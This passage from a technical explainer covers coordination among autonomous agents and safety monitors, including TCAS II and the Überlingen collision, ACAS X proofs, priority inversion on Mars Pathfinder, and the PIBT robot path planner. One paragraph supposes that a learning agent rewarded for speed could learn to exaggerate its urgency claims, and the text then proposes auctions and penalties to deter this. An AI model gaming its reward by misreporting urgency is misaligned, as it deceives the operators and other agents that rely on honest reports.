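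Three cars cannot deadlock, because one driver has nobody on the right. That driver goes first and the other two follow in turn. A designer who tests the rule with only two or three cars will never see it deadlock.

A tie-break can repair the right-hand rule. When cars occupy all four approaches, the car with the lowest identity number goes first, and the right-hand rule then works for the other three. If a new car immediately fills the gap, the tie-break applies again, so at least one car always gets through. Some precedence rules for road vehicles come with proofs that the vehicles can never end up waiting for each other in a loop.

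### How two TCAS II units choose opposite directions

Airliners have carried monitors that rank one another since 1990, when the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) entered regular service in the United States. TCAS II warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

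The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its introduction to the system why the aircraft have to communicate. Developers in the 1950s and 1960s tried systems that worked without the other aircraft's cooperation, but these proved impractical. Two aircraft that both climb may still collide, so they need a reliable data link to make sure they choose opposite directions.

In most encounters, one unit detects the threat slightly before the other, and the exchange goes as follows:

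1. Each unit tracks nearby aircraft by interrogating their transponders, the radio devices that reply to radar. It divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time until they are closest.
2. When this time falls below a threshold, and the altitudes are also too close, the first unit declares a threat. It checks whether the other aircraft has sent a message about its intentions and finds none.
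3. The first unit projects its own aircraft's path for a climb and for a descent. It normally chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.
4. It sends the other aircraft a message that restricts it to the opposite direction, and repeats the message every second. A unit that has chosen to climb tells the other to choose a downward advisory.
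5. The second unit declares a threat, finds the message and chooses the opposite direction. It still decides for itself how strong its advisory should be.

This scheme ranks units by order of arrival but needs no shared clock. The second unit can detect its position because it already has a message.

Sometimes both units declare a threat at the same moment. Neither has received the other's message yet, so each chooses a direction from the geometry, and both may choose the same one. The Mode S address, an identity number that the transponder transmits, breaks the tie. The unit with the higher address detects the clash and reverses its choice.

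The tie-break relies on correct addresses, which someone has to maintain. In February 2026, after a collision near Washington, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the US Army check at least once a year that its aircraft transmit their assigned addresses (NTSB, 2026).

The units can also reverse an agreed direction if an aircraft's movements make it a bad choice. Under version 7.0 and later, only the aircraft with the lower address may start a reversal, so the two cannot issue competing ones. It reverses its own advisory and signals the other aircraft, which then reverses too. This can happen only once per encounter. A separate exception applies at the start of an encounter, when a unit may under certain conditions reject a choice by the other aircraft that would make their altitudes cross.

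With three or more aircraft, agreement between each pair may not be enough. TCAS II looks for one advisory, or a combination such as "do not climb" and "do not descend", that keeps its own aircraft clear of all threats. The FAA acknowledges that the result may not provide the intended separation from every threat.

The evidence for TCAS II comes mainly from simulation and service experience. According to the FAA, safety studies found that the system would cut near midair collisions to less than ten per cent of the number without it, even though it would cause a few itself. This result depends on the other aircraft reporting its altitude accurately and not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advisory, and on the pilots responding as the software expects. The software allows five seconds for a pilot to start responding to a first advisory.

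### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154M with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had the collision avoidance system TCAS II, version 7. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), shows how the aircraft collided, killing everyone on board both, even though the agreement between their two monitors worked.

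| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent, which the crew follows |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent by radio |
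| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

The two units issued their advisories simultaneously and chose opposite directions, so they did not need the address tie-break. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so the units advised the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb to keep their paths from crossing.

The controller in Zurich did not know about the advisories. He did not hear the Boeing crew's report, and the link that would have let TCAS send its advisories to the ground automatically was not yet in operation. He was handling two workstations alone while his colleague rested, and a telephone failure had distracted him. He issued the instruction at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated.

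In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official function on the flight pointed out the advisory, saying "It says climb". The captain replied, "He is guiding us down". The BFU found the decision understandable from the captain's point of view. The controller had sounded urgent and mentioned the other aircraft, and the crew had already begun to descend. The captain may also not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advisory.

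The aircraft could have stayed apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS or both had obeyed the controller. TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, while the controller told the Tupolev to descend and expected the Boeing to stay level. Both aircraft descended because the Tupolev's crew put the controller first and the Boeing's crew put TCAS first. The ranking between the two monitors had no ties or loops, but it didn't cover the controller, who could also command one of the aircraft.

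The written rules could be read as supporting either the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's flight manual described visual lookout and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets international aviation standards, let pilots use their "best judgement". Guidance from the European Joint Aviation Authorities said that a pilot who received conflicting instructions should follow TCAS, but it was not legally binding on either operator. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean that the controller came first.

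A reversal might still have saved both aircraft by telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to keep descending. According to the BFU, version 7 could reverse an advisory only if the new direction offered a greater separation of more than 100 feet and the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in that direction. At least nine seconds also had to have passed since the first advisory, and at least four had to remain before the predicted collision. The aircraft were descending less than 100 feet apart in altitude, so they never met the conditions for a reversal. The strengthened advisory made matters worse because the difference in altitude shrank when the Boeing crew descended faster.

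The address rule created a further difficulty. Under the rule that the FAA describes, only the unit with the lower address can start a reversal. The Tupolev's address was 154F38 in hexadecimal and the Boeing's was 894012, so a reversal could come only from the Tupolev's unit, which the Tupolev's crew was not following.

The lesson for designers is to list everyone and everything that can command the agent before ranking them. The list may include a remote operator, a fleet manager and a traffic controller as well as the onboard monitors. All the agents then need to use the same ranking, and anyone or anything ranked below a monitor needs to know when that monitor has taken control. Under ICAO's procedures at the time, a controller had to stop trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reported an advisory. The controller could not follow this procedure because he never heard the report.

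### Changes after the collision

The BFU concluded that the only procedure that could be allowed was for the crew to follow the advisory without delay and then tell the controller. Code7700, a website for pilots, reports in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that ICAO now also puts TCAS advisories ahead of controllers' instructions. *TCAS II version 7.1* lists a 2011 European regulation that sets common requirements and operating procedures for airborne collision avoidance.

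The developers also changed the software so that it no longer assumed every agent would follow the ranking. Version 7.1, whose standard the FAA dates to June 2008, recognises when two aircraft close in altitude are climbing or descending together because one pilot is disobeying an advisory, and can then reverse the advisories. The FAA links the change to Überlingen and to a near collision in Japan in 2001, in which pilots also flew opposite to an advisory.

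Version 7.1 also replaced the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The correct response was always to reduce vertical speed, but some pilots increased it. The new command, "Level off, level off", is sometimes stronger than the situation requires, but it is much harder to misread.

The FAA explains that cockpit alerts for windshear and for dangerous proximity to the ground have priority over TCAS's spoken alerts and silence them while active. That ranking is sensible for one aircraft, but a pilot who pulls up to avoid the ground may be moving in the direction that TCAS has assigned to the other aircraft. TCAS reduces this risk by not issuing advisories to descend when the aircraft is below about 1,100 feet. Because a ranking within one agent can undo an agreement between two, designers need to check the rankings within and between agents together.

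### ACAS X

ACAS X, the FAA's successor to TCAS II, looks up a score for each possible advisory in precomputed tables, whereas TCAS II follows handwritten rules. The version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, coordinates the same way as TCAS II so that the two systems can work together. Each aircraft tells the other which vertical direction to avoid, and if their choices conflict, their addresses determine which one gives way.

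Researchers have formally verified models of ACAS X. The theorem that *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) revisits has the form

$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L^{-1}) \rightarrow \big[\big((\mathit{advisory};\, ?L^{-1} \cup \mathit{skip});\ \mathit{acc};\ \mathit{motion}\big)^{*}\big]\ \mathit{nocol}.$$

Here $L^{-1}$ describes the situations in which the current advisory will remain safe without a further one. The expression in square brackets is a cycle that can repeat any number of times. In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the $L^{-1}$ test or keeps the old one. The aircraft then accelerates and moves. According to the theorem, no sequence of these cycles ends in a collision if the aircraft starts in a safe situation and some basic initial conditions hold.

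The proof is about a monitor, so a designer does not have to adapt it from computing jobs, but it relies on several assumptions, including one about the pilot's reaction time. The model does not cover a crew that flies against its advisory, as happened at Überlingen. The formula also contains only one stream of advisories, so it does not establish that two units will always agree through their messages. The proof applies to the real system only where the advisories in the tables pass the $L^{-1}$ test.

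*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption that the other aircraft flies predictably. It treats the encounter as a game between two players who decide independently, and identifies conditions under which one aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids the other. This approach is useful when the other agent has no monitor or ignores its monitor.

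International standards already allow ACAS X. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, applicable since November 2022, introduced ACAS Xa and ACAS Xo. ACAS Xo prevents unwanted alerts in situations such as approaches to parallel runways.

In 2026, the United States is debating whether to make ACAS X compulsory. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to require the appropriate version of ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and to require retrofits for existing ones. It also wants helicopters in the busiest airspace to carry ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft. In simulations of the accident that the NTSB presented in January 2026, a development version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than half.

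Any requirement will probably take years. The bill summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) would give a committee a year to study ACAS Xa, and the FAA 18 months to propose a rule and another 18 months to make it final. In July, Homendy insisted that all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations were necessary to prevent a repeat (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026). *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in November House and Senate lawmakers agreed on requirements for equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts, but were still negotiating the military provisions.

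### Agents that exaggerate their urgency

TCAS II does not let an aircraft claim that it is in a greater hurry than another. Each unit calculates the danger from its own measurements of distance and closing speed, but it also relies on the other aircraft's reported altitude, so a faulty or dishonest report could make the calculation wrong. The ALERT Act would require any collision-avoidance technology under one of its new rules to base resolution advisories on at least two sources of data. Designers of ground robots can similarly calculate urgency from data that other agents or fixed sensors can check, such as battery charge or distance to an obstacle.

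Sometimes only an agent's owner knows how urgent its task is. For example, only a delivery robot's owner may know how much a late parcel will cost. If the agent with the highest claimed urgency goes first and exaggeration carries no penalty, every owner does best by claiming the maximum. All the claims are then equal, and the tie-break rule decides which agent goes first. This can happen without malice, because a learning system rewarded for fast deliveries could discover the same strategy.

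A second-price auction removes the incentive to exaggerate. The agent with the highest claim goes first and pays an amount equal to the second-highest claim. Let $v$ be what going first is really worth to an agent and $b$ the highest claim among the others. If the agent goes first, it gains

$$v - b.$$

Its claim affects whether it wins, but not the price. It benefits from winning exactly when $v$ is greater than $b$, and an honest claim makes it win in exactly those cases.

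The idea extends to a queue in which every agent takes the same time to pass. Each agent states what one turn of delay costs it, the agents pass in order from highest stated cost to lowest, and each pays the total delay cost it imposes on those behind it. Suppose the true costs are 8 for Red, 5 for Amber and 2 for Blue. Red pays $5 + 2 = 7$, Amber pays 2 and Blue pays nothing. If Amber claims 9, it moves ahead of Red and avoids a delay that would cost it 5, but its payment rises from 2 to 10, leaving it 3 worse off.

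These results come from auction theory and do not depend on whether the agents have monitors. They assume that the agents care about payments, see the same bids or trust whoever collects them, and do not collude. Two robots with the same owner could agree to bid low to keep the price down. An auction also favours whoever has the most money, so it is a poor way to decide whether an ambulance goes first. A safer arrangement uses physical evidence to settle emergencies and bids only for commercial urgency.

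Credits can take the place of money. In one type of scheme proposed for road junctions, the agent that goes first gives credits to the agent that waits. Nobody can buy these credits, so an agent that claims urgency every time soon runs out, while one that often waits builds up credits for when it is in a hurry. The simple proof for the second-price auction no longer applies, because the value of a credit depends on future conflicts.

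Where agents cannot pay at all, an operator can check some of the claims afterwards and penalise false ones. If a lie gains an agent $g$ and the operator catches it with probability $q$, the penalty $F$ deters lying when

$$qF > g.$$

For example, if a false claim of urgency saves a robot 30 seconds and the operator checks one urgent claim in 20, the penalty has to be more than 600 seconds of waiting to deter false claims. But honest robots sometimes misjudge their urgency, and a penalty that large could discourage them from reporting a real emergency.

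## Preventing priority inversion

Priority inversion occurs when lower-priority parties hold up a higher-priority one. The main remedies come from research on computing jobs that share one processor. The better known remedy, priority inheritance, also has a version for robots.

### How a 3-millisecond wait becomes 53

In a real-time computer, the processor runs the highest-priority job that is ready, interrupting a lower-priority job if necessary. Jobs that share data protect it with a lock, which only one job can hold at a time. The work a job does while holding a lock is its critical section.

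Suppose jobs H, M and L have high, medium and low priority. H and L share data behind a lock, and L needs 4 milliseconds (ms) in its critical section. M never uses the lock.

| Time (ms) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | L starts and takes the lock |
| 1 | H arrives and takes the processor from L |
| 2 | H asks for the lock and has to wait, so L resumes with 3 ms left |
| 3 | M arrives and takes the processor from L |
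| 53 | M finishes, and L resumes with 2 ms left |
| 55 | L releases the lock, and H continues |

H should wait 3 ms for L to finish, but it waits 53 ms because of a job that doesn't use the lock. If more medium-priority jobs arrive, H waits for those too.

The simplest remedy is to let every job keep the processor until it leaves its critical section. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, consider this suitable only for very short critical sections, because an urgent job would have to wait through a long one even if it never used the lock. They analyse two better rules.

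### Priority inheritance

The priority inheritance protocol has four rules:

1. The highest-priority ready job runs. It needs the lock before it can enter a critical section, and it waits if another job has the lock. When the holder releases the lock, the highest-priority job waiting for it can continue.
2. A job that keeps higher-priority jobs waiting runs at the highest of their priorities. When it leaves the critical section, it returns to the priority it had on entering.
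3. Inheritance passes along a chain. If L keeps M waiting and M keeps H waiting, L gets H's priority.
4. A job can take the processor from another only if its priority is higher than the other's current priority, inherited or not.

In the example, L inherits H's priority at 2 ms. M arrives at 3 ms but can't interrupt L, which releases the lock at 5 ms, so H waits only 3 ms. M has to wait for L even though M doesn't use the lock, but otherwise M would delay H.

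The protocol limits the total wait as well. A lower-priority job can delay H only if it is already in a critical section when H arrives. Once it leaves, H outranks it and it can't delay H again, so each lower-priority job costs H at most one critical section. Each lock also costs H at most one, because only one job can hold it at a time. With $n$ lower-priority jobs and $m$ locks that could delay H, the wait is therefore at most

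$$\min(n, m) \text{ critical sections.}$$

This bound assumes that something else prevents deadlock, because inheritance does not. Suppose L takes lock B, and then H arrives, takes lock A and requests B. L inherits H's priority and resumes, but then requests A. Each job now waits for the other, and L's higher priority doesn't help because L can't run until H releases A.

### The priority ceiling protocol

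The priority ceiling protocol prevents this deadlock by sometimes refusing a lock that is free. Every lock has a ceiling, which is the priority of the highest-ranked job that may ever use it. The protocol keeps the inheritance rules and adds a stricter test for taking a lock:

- A job may take a lock only if its priority is higher than the ceilings of all the locks that other jobs currently hold.
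- If the job fails this test, it waits, and the job holding the lock with the highest ceiling inherits its priority.

In the deadlock example, H and L both use A and B, so both ceilings equal H's priority. L holds B when H requests A. A is free, but H has to wait because its priority is not higher than B's ceiling. L takes A, finishes its work and releases both locks, and then H takes them. A job with a higher priority than H that uses neither A nor B could still interrupt L and take another lock immediately.

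Sha and colleagues prove that this protocol prevents deadlock and that a job waits for at most one critical section of a lower-priority job. To rule out deadlock, they consider a job that interrupts another's critical section and then enters its own. Because of the ceiling test, the interrupted job can't inherit a priority as high as the interrupting job's until the interrupting job has finished. A loop of waiting jobs would require the interrupted job to inherit such a priority earlier, so deadlock can't occur.

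The difference between the bounds can be large. Suppose H needs three locks in turn, and three lower-priority jobs each use a different one, for 4, 6 and 9 ms. In the worst case under inheritance, the lowest-ranked job takes its lock, the next interrupts it and takes another, and the third does the same just before H arrives. H then waits for all three, which takes $4 + 6 + 9 = 19$ ms. If the 4 ms and 6 ms sections used the same lock, only one of those jobs could hold it at a time, and the worst case would fall to $6 + 9 = 15$ ms.

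Under the priority ceiling protocol, all three locks have H's priority as their ceiling. Once one of the lower-priority jobs holds a lock, the other two fail the test. H therefore waits for at most one of them to leave its critical section, which takes no more than 9 ms.

| Rule | Longest wait for lower-priority jobs | In the example | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks only | No limit | No limit | Possible |
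| Priority inheritance | $\min(n, m)$ critical sections | 19 ms | Possible |
| Priority ceilings | One critical section | 9 ms | Impossible |

These figures are the input for response-time analysis, which checks whether every job can meet its deadline.

Unlike inheritance, ceilings require the designer to know in advance which jobs may use which locks. They also sometimes make jobs wait when no deadlock would have occurred. Many operating systems offer a simpler variant that raises a job's priority to the lock's ceiling as soon as it takes the lock. The worst-case wait is the same, and the system doesn't need to track which job is waiting for which.

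### Mars Pathfinder

In 1997 the computer on the Mars Pathfinder lander repeatedly reset itself while on Mars. Glenn Reeves, who led the team that wrote the spacecraft's software, explains the cause in *What really happend on Mars?*

One processor ran everything. Eight times a second, it exchanged data with sensors and other devices over a shared link. A distribution task passed on the data that had arrived, and then a scheduling task set up the next exchange. The scheduling task had the highest priority apart from one operating-system task, and the distribution task ranked just below the task for entry and landing. The task for the weather instrument was among the lowest. The failure developed as follows:

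1. The weather task took a lock inside the operating system's message service.
2. Medium-priority tasks took the processor before the weather task could release the lock.
3. The distribution task tried to send new data to the weather task, needed the same lock and had to wait.
4. More medium-priority tasks ran, so the weather task still couldn't release the lock.
5. The scheduling task started, checked whether distribution had finished, found that it had not, and triggered a reset.

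The check in the last step was a safety monitor. Its rule was that distribution must finish before scheduling begins, and its backup action was to restart the computer. The monitor worked as its designers intended, and the spacecraft lost none of the data it had already collected. Each restart returned the computer to a known state, but it also postponed the remaining activities until the next day and left the software fault in place.

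The team repeated the same activities in a laboratory while a tool recorded what the operating system was doing. They reproduced the failure in less than 18 hours, and the recording clearly showed the inversion. The lock belonged to VxWorks, a commercial operating system from Wind River Systems. Wind River had left priority inheritance off for this lock to make the software faster, and the team needed to change only one setting to turn it on.

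The team still hesitated to change the setting on a spacecraft that was already on Mars. Reeves (1999) gives four reasons in *Priority Inversion*. The setting applied to every lock of this type, and the team had no easy way to change only the faulty one. They also didn't know how the change would affect the rest of the software, how much it would slow the computer, or whether the message service would behave differently. Wind River's engineers concluded that the slowdown would be minimal and that the service would work as before if only one task waited for each message channel, as on Pathfinder. After extensive tests, the team sent the change to Mars, and it corrected the problem.

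Tests before launch had missed the fault because it could occur only when the weather instrument was collecting data while the medium-priority tasks were busy. The team had tested up to what they considered the best case for data rates and scientific activity, but the real mission exceeded it. They saw a reset before landing but couldn't reproduce it, and they gave it a low priority while they worked on the landing software. Several other locks in the software already had inheritance turned on, and Reeves writes that the team "just missed" this one.

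Tests for priority inversion should put a heavy load on the medium-priority tasks, including those that never use the lock, because running only the two tasks that share the lock will never reveal the problem.

### A mistake in the 1990 proof

The second inheritance rule returns a job to the priority it had when it entered a critical section. That priority is too low if the job still holds another lock that a higher-priority job needs.

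Suppose a low-priority job, L, takes lock A and then lock B. While L holds both, a higher-priority job, G, asks for A, and a job with still higher priority, H, asks for B. L inherits H's priority, finishes with B and releases it. Under the 1990 rule, L then drops to its original low priority, because it had that priority when it took B. H continues, but G is still waiting for A. A job with a priority between L's and G's can take the processor from L and delay G indefinitely. L should have dropped to G's priority, the highest among the jobs still waiting for a lock that L holds.

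Victor Yodaiken, an operating-system developer, pointed out the mistake. *Priority Inheritance Protocol Proved Correct*, by Zhang, Urban and Wu, corrects the rule and gives a new proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. It proves that the job with the highest priority at a given moment can from then on be delayed only by jobs that already held or were waiting for a lock at that moment, so lower-priority jobs that start later can't add to the delay.

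The journal version, *Priority Inheritance Protocol Proved Correct* (2019), also proves a finite limit on the delay. It assumes that the jobs causing the delay release their locks after a finite number of steps and that only a limited number of new jobs start. It allows critical sections to overlap in any way, whereas the original proof by Sha and colleagues required them to be nested or separate. Both versions assume that no circular wait occurs. Zhang, Urban and Wu also found the same flaw in five textbooks, so a designer who implements inheritance from a textbook should check this rule.

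The mistake was only part of Yodaiken's objection. Yodaiken (2004), in *Against priority inheritance*, calls the protocol a poor choice for most real-time projects because of its limitations, dangers and cost. He would instead design the system so that inversion can't arise, for example by making critical sections uninterruptible. Replying to an earlier version of the paper, Doug Locke of the software company TimeSys accepts in *Priority Inheritance* (2002) that the technical arguments are generally correct but disputes the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues object that uninterruptible critical sections don't help when high-priority jobs have hard deadlines. Much of this dispute depends on how long the critical sections are. If they are all shorter than the delay an urgent job can tolerate, making them uninterruptible is simpler and less error-prone than priority inheritance.

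### What carries over to agents

The results apply most directly to several monitors running on one computer, because each monitor is a computing job. A collision monitor may outrank every other monitor on a drone and still send its command too late, because it is waiting for sensor data that a logging job has locked. A designer therefore needs to check both the ranking that decides which monitor's command the drone follows and the ranking that decides which job gets the processor.

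Priority inversion is harder to prevent between separate agents because each has its own processor and motors. A higher priority gives a job more processor time, but it doesn't make a robot drive faster. It helps only if the robot is waiting for something allocated by priority. In the warehouse example, Blue kept losing one aisle to Amber while Red waited for Blue to leave another. If Blue had inherited Red's priority, it would have entered the first aisle the next time Amber left it.

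The protocols can fail on computers with several processors. *The Case for Migratory Priority Inheritance in Linux* (Brandenburg and Bastoni) finds that inheritance is ineffective if some jobs can't run on every processor. If a job on one processor waits for a lock held by a job on another, the holder inherits the waiting job's priority. But a more important job on the holder's processor can still interrupt the holder, which delays the waiting job because of a job it would otherwise never have competed with. *Multiprocessor Real-Time Locking Protocols* (2019) reports that ceilings fail for the same reason, because a lock's ceiling can be lower than the priority of a job that doesn't use the lock. Robots have a similar limitation, since one robot can't use another's motors to finish its manoeuvre.

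Zhang and colleagues also note that releasing a lock and taking it again takes a little time, and a low-priority job on another processor can take the lock in between. Similarly, a low-ranked robot near an aisle might drive in just as the previous one leaves, before a waiting high-ranked robot can react. A central controller can prevent this by assigning the aisle to the waiting robot before another robot may enter.

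With such a controller, ceilings prevent deadlock even when the agents move at the same time, provided the controller grants resources one at a time and compares the agents' fixed priorities. Suppose a loop of waiting agents formed, and agent P was the last of them to receive a resource. P is now waiting because another agent in the loop, Q, holds a resource whose ceiling is at least as high as P's priority. Q already held that resource when P received its last one, so the controller would have refused P, and the loop could not have formed. This argument holds for any number of processors.

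The limit of one critical section is weaker for robots. On a single processor, lower-priority jobs can't take new locks while H is running, but a low-ranked robot can enter an aisle while a high-ranked one is driving elsewhere. The high-ranked robot may therefore have to wait for one critical section each time it arrives at an aisle without already holding one. Sha and colleagues prove a similar result, that a job that pauses $k$ times may have to wait for $k + 1$ critical sections.

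Two other assumptions are less reliable for agents than for jobs:

- **Critical sections end.** A robot that breaks down in an aisle never releases it, and a software agent may keep a file locked while it waits days for someone's approval. Neither protocol then limits the wait.
- **The designer knows who needs what.** Ceilings require this, but a warehouse may send any robot to any aisle. Every ceiling then equals the highest priority in the building, and the controller lets only one robot at a time into the aisles. This prevents deadlock but wastes most of the warehouse.

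### Priority Inheritance with Backtracking

A job holding a lock usually has to finish its work before releasing it, but a robot blocking the way can often just move. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019), in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, use this to build PIBT, a planner for large groups of robots. PIBT treats the floor as a graph, a set of points with links between neighbouring ones. At each time step, every robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring point. Two robots may not occupy the same point or swap places.

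PIBT plans one step at a time:

1. The priority of every robot that has not reached its goal rises by 1. A robot at its goal drops back to its starting priority, a unique number between 0 and 1 that also prevents ties.
2. The highest-priority robot without a move claims the available point nearest its goal, which may be the one where it already stands.
3. If another robot without a move is standing there, that robot inherits the first one's priority and has to find a move immediately. It can't take a point that another robot has claimed or swap places with the robot pushing it, but it can push other robots in turn.
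4. If the pushed robot finds a move, the push succeeds. If it can't, it stays put, and the robot that pushed it tries its next choice. This is the backtracking.
5. The planner repeats steps 2 to 4 until every robot has a move, and then they all move together.

Inheritance is necessary because a low-ranked robot blocking a high-ranked one may have only one point it can move to, and a medium-ranked robot may be heading for the same point. Without inheritance, the medium-ranked robot chooses first and traps the low-ranked one. Inheriting the high-ranked robot's priority lets the low-ranked robot choose first, so the medium-ranked one has to go elsewhere.

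Backtracking handles chains of pushes that end at a robot with no free point to move to. In one example, such a chain runs through five robots. The failure passes back two places to a robot that can push in another direction, and two more robots move out of its way.

Okumura and colleagues prove that every robot reaches its goal within

$$d \times n$$

time steps, where $n$ is the number of robots and $d$ is the largest distance between any two points on the graph. For 20 robots on an open grid of 10 by 10 points, $d$ is 18, so each robot arrives within 360 steps. The theorem covers robots on a graph and does not mention safety monitors.

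Every pair of neighbouring points must lie on a simple cycle, which is a route that returns to its start without visiting any other point twice. Suppose the top-ranked robot wants to move to the next point on such a cycle. Any robot there can be pushed along the cycle, and so can the one after it. If the whole cycle is full, the last robot moves into the point that the top-ranked robot is leaving. The top-ranked robot therefore gets closer to its goal with each step and arrives within $d$ steps. Its priority then drops, and another robot becomes top-ranked.

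Under PIBT, a robot that has somewhere else to go must give up its place when a higher-priority robot needs it. This removes one of the conditions for deadlock that Coffman and colleagues identified, so PIBT avoids the deadlock that can still occur with ordinary priority inheritance.

A dead end breaks the graph condition. If a robot is at the end of a dead-end aisle and a higher-ranked robot needs that spot, the lower-ranked one has no way out. The push fails at that step and every later one, so the higher-ranked robot stays where it is. A single corridor between two halves of a building also breaks the condition. A designer can satisfy it by adding a second connection or replacing a two-way corridor with a one-way loop.

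The theorem also doesn't guarantee that all the robots will be at their goals at the same time. A robot that has arrived has a low priority, so others may push it away. This is acceptable in a warehouse, where a robot that delivers one load immediately gets another, but not if all the robots have to finish in a particular formation.

In simulation, PIBT planned routes for 1,000 robots on a map with 43,151 points in at most five seconds on an ordinary laptop. On average, the routes were less than 1.5 times as long as the best possible routes.

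Safety monitors complicate the guarantee because PIBT assumes that every robot completes its planned move. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) notes that the method is for robots that move without delays. If a person steps in front of a robot and its monitor stops it, the robots behind it have to stop too. A weaker bound holds if monitors only hold robots in place and the planner restarts from their actual positions. Each interrupted step then delays the top-ranked robot by at most one step, so with $D$ interrupted steps, every robot arrives within $d \times n + D$ steps. But if a monitor stops a robot permanently, $D$ has no limit.

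### Robots that turn or need time to stop

Real warehouse robots often have to turn before they can drive off, so a robot that accepts a push may still be in the same place at the next step. This undermines the proof, which relies on the pushed robot leaving at once.

Recent versions of PIBT plan further ahead. *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025) has each robot plan several actions at a time, which gives it time to turn and leave. *Scalable Long-Horizon Planning with Staggered Updates for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) notes that this approach plans only three to five actions ahead and that each planned path can push at most one lower-priority robot.

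A longer path may run into several robots, making it unclear which should inherit the priority or plan first. *Planning over MAPF Agent Dependencies via Multi-Dependency PIBT* (2026) extends the method to such cases. It also explains that when two robots enter a corridor from opposite ends, one-step planning makes the lower-ranked robot back up after they meet, while planning further ahead can let it wait outside.

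Vehicles that can't stop immediately need another change, because the original method keeps a robot in place when its plan fails. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) replaces this with a stop path, the shortest path on which the vehicle can come to rest. If a vehicle's preferred path conflicts with the stop path of another vehicle that has no path yet, the second vehicle inherits the first one's priority and plans next. The stop path is a backup action like a safety monitor's, so the planner and the monitor could share it.

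*Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026) reports the most extensive tests of robots that turn. Its planner keeps PIBT's one-step method but lets a robot claim a point, turn towards it and move later, while the robots behind it wait. In a ring of robots that are all due to move forward, those facing the wrong way turn first, and none moves until all face the right way. Tao and colleagues prove that this causes no collisions within the ring.

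They also added two mechanisms to prevent standstills. The first looks for two robots that block each other near a dead end and checks whether they have room to change places. If they do, it temporarily suspends the ranking, and the higher-ranked robot backs away to let the other out. The second mechanism counts how often one robot pushes another. After two pushes by the same robot, the pushed robot tries its possible moves in random order the next time, so that it doesn't keep retreating along the same route. Without this mechanism, 100 robots on a warehouse map took 36 per cent longer to finish than with the best setting.

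Tao and colleagues tested the planner on five standard maps with up to 100 robots and on the warehouse map with up to 1,000. It solved every case, and even the largest took less than three seconds. An earlier version without the two mechanisms solved 92 per cent of the cases with 1,000 robots and did much worse on a map with randomly placed obstacles, where dead ends are common. The planner's perfect score is an experimental result, however, and the collision proof does not guarantee that every robot will arrive on an untested map.

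## Preventing circular waits for shared resources

If Red is in aisle X and needs Y while Blue is in Y and needs X, a ranking cannot undo the deadlock. The mistake was letting Blue into Y while Red was in X. A scheme that prevents deadlock has to act before Blue enters, while Y is still free.

Coffman and colleagues list four conditions for deadlock. Two are hard to remove in a warehouse, because two robots do not fit in one aisle and a robot that cannot back out cannot give up its aisle early. A robot could avoid holding one aisle while waiting for another by reserving every aisle it needs at once, but it might wait a long time for all of them to be free. The remedies below let agents hold one resource while they wait for another, but prevent the waits from forming a loop.

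### Claiming resources in a fixed order

The designer numbers the resources, and an agent may claim only a resource with a higher number than any it already holds. Suppose X is number 1 and Y is number 2. Red claims X and then Y. Blue wants to use Y before X, but it still has to claim X first. If Red already has X, Blue waits while holding neither resource, so Red can enter Y and then leave.

To see why this always works, suppose that $k$ agents are waiting in a loop, and let $r_i$ be the number of the resource that agent $i$ is waiting for. The next agent in the loop holds that resource, so it can only be waiting for one with a higher number. Going round the loop gives

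$$r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_k < r_1,$$

which is impossible. The argument comes from computing, but it holds for robots too if each robot claims an aisle before entering it. It needs no central controller and no ranking of the agents.

Space sits idle under this scheme because Blue holds X the whole time it works in Y, even though nobody is using X. On a one-way ring of four segments numbered 1 to 4, a robot driving from segment 3 through 4 to 1 has to claim segment 1 before it enters segment 3.

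Every agent must follow the order, because a single robot that claims Y before X can deadlock with any robot that claims X first. The order also doesn't determine which robot gets a resource when it becomes free, so a strict ranking at the entrance to X can still starve Blue.

### Granting a claim only if everyone can still finish
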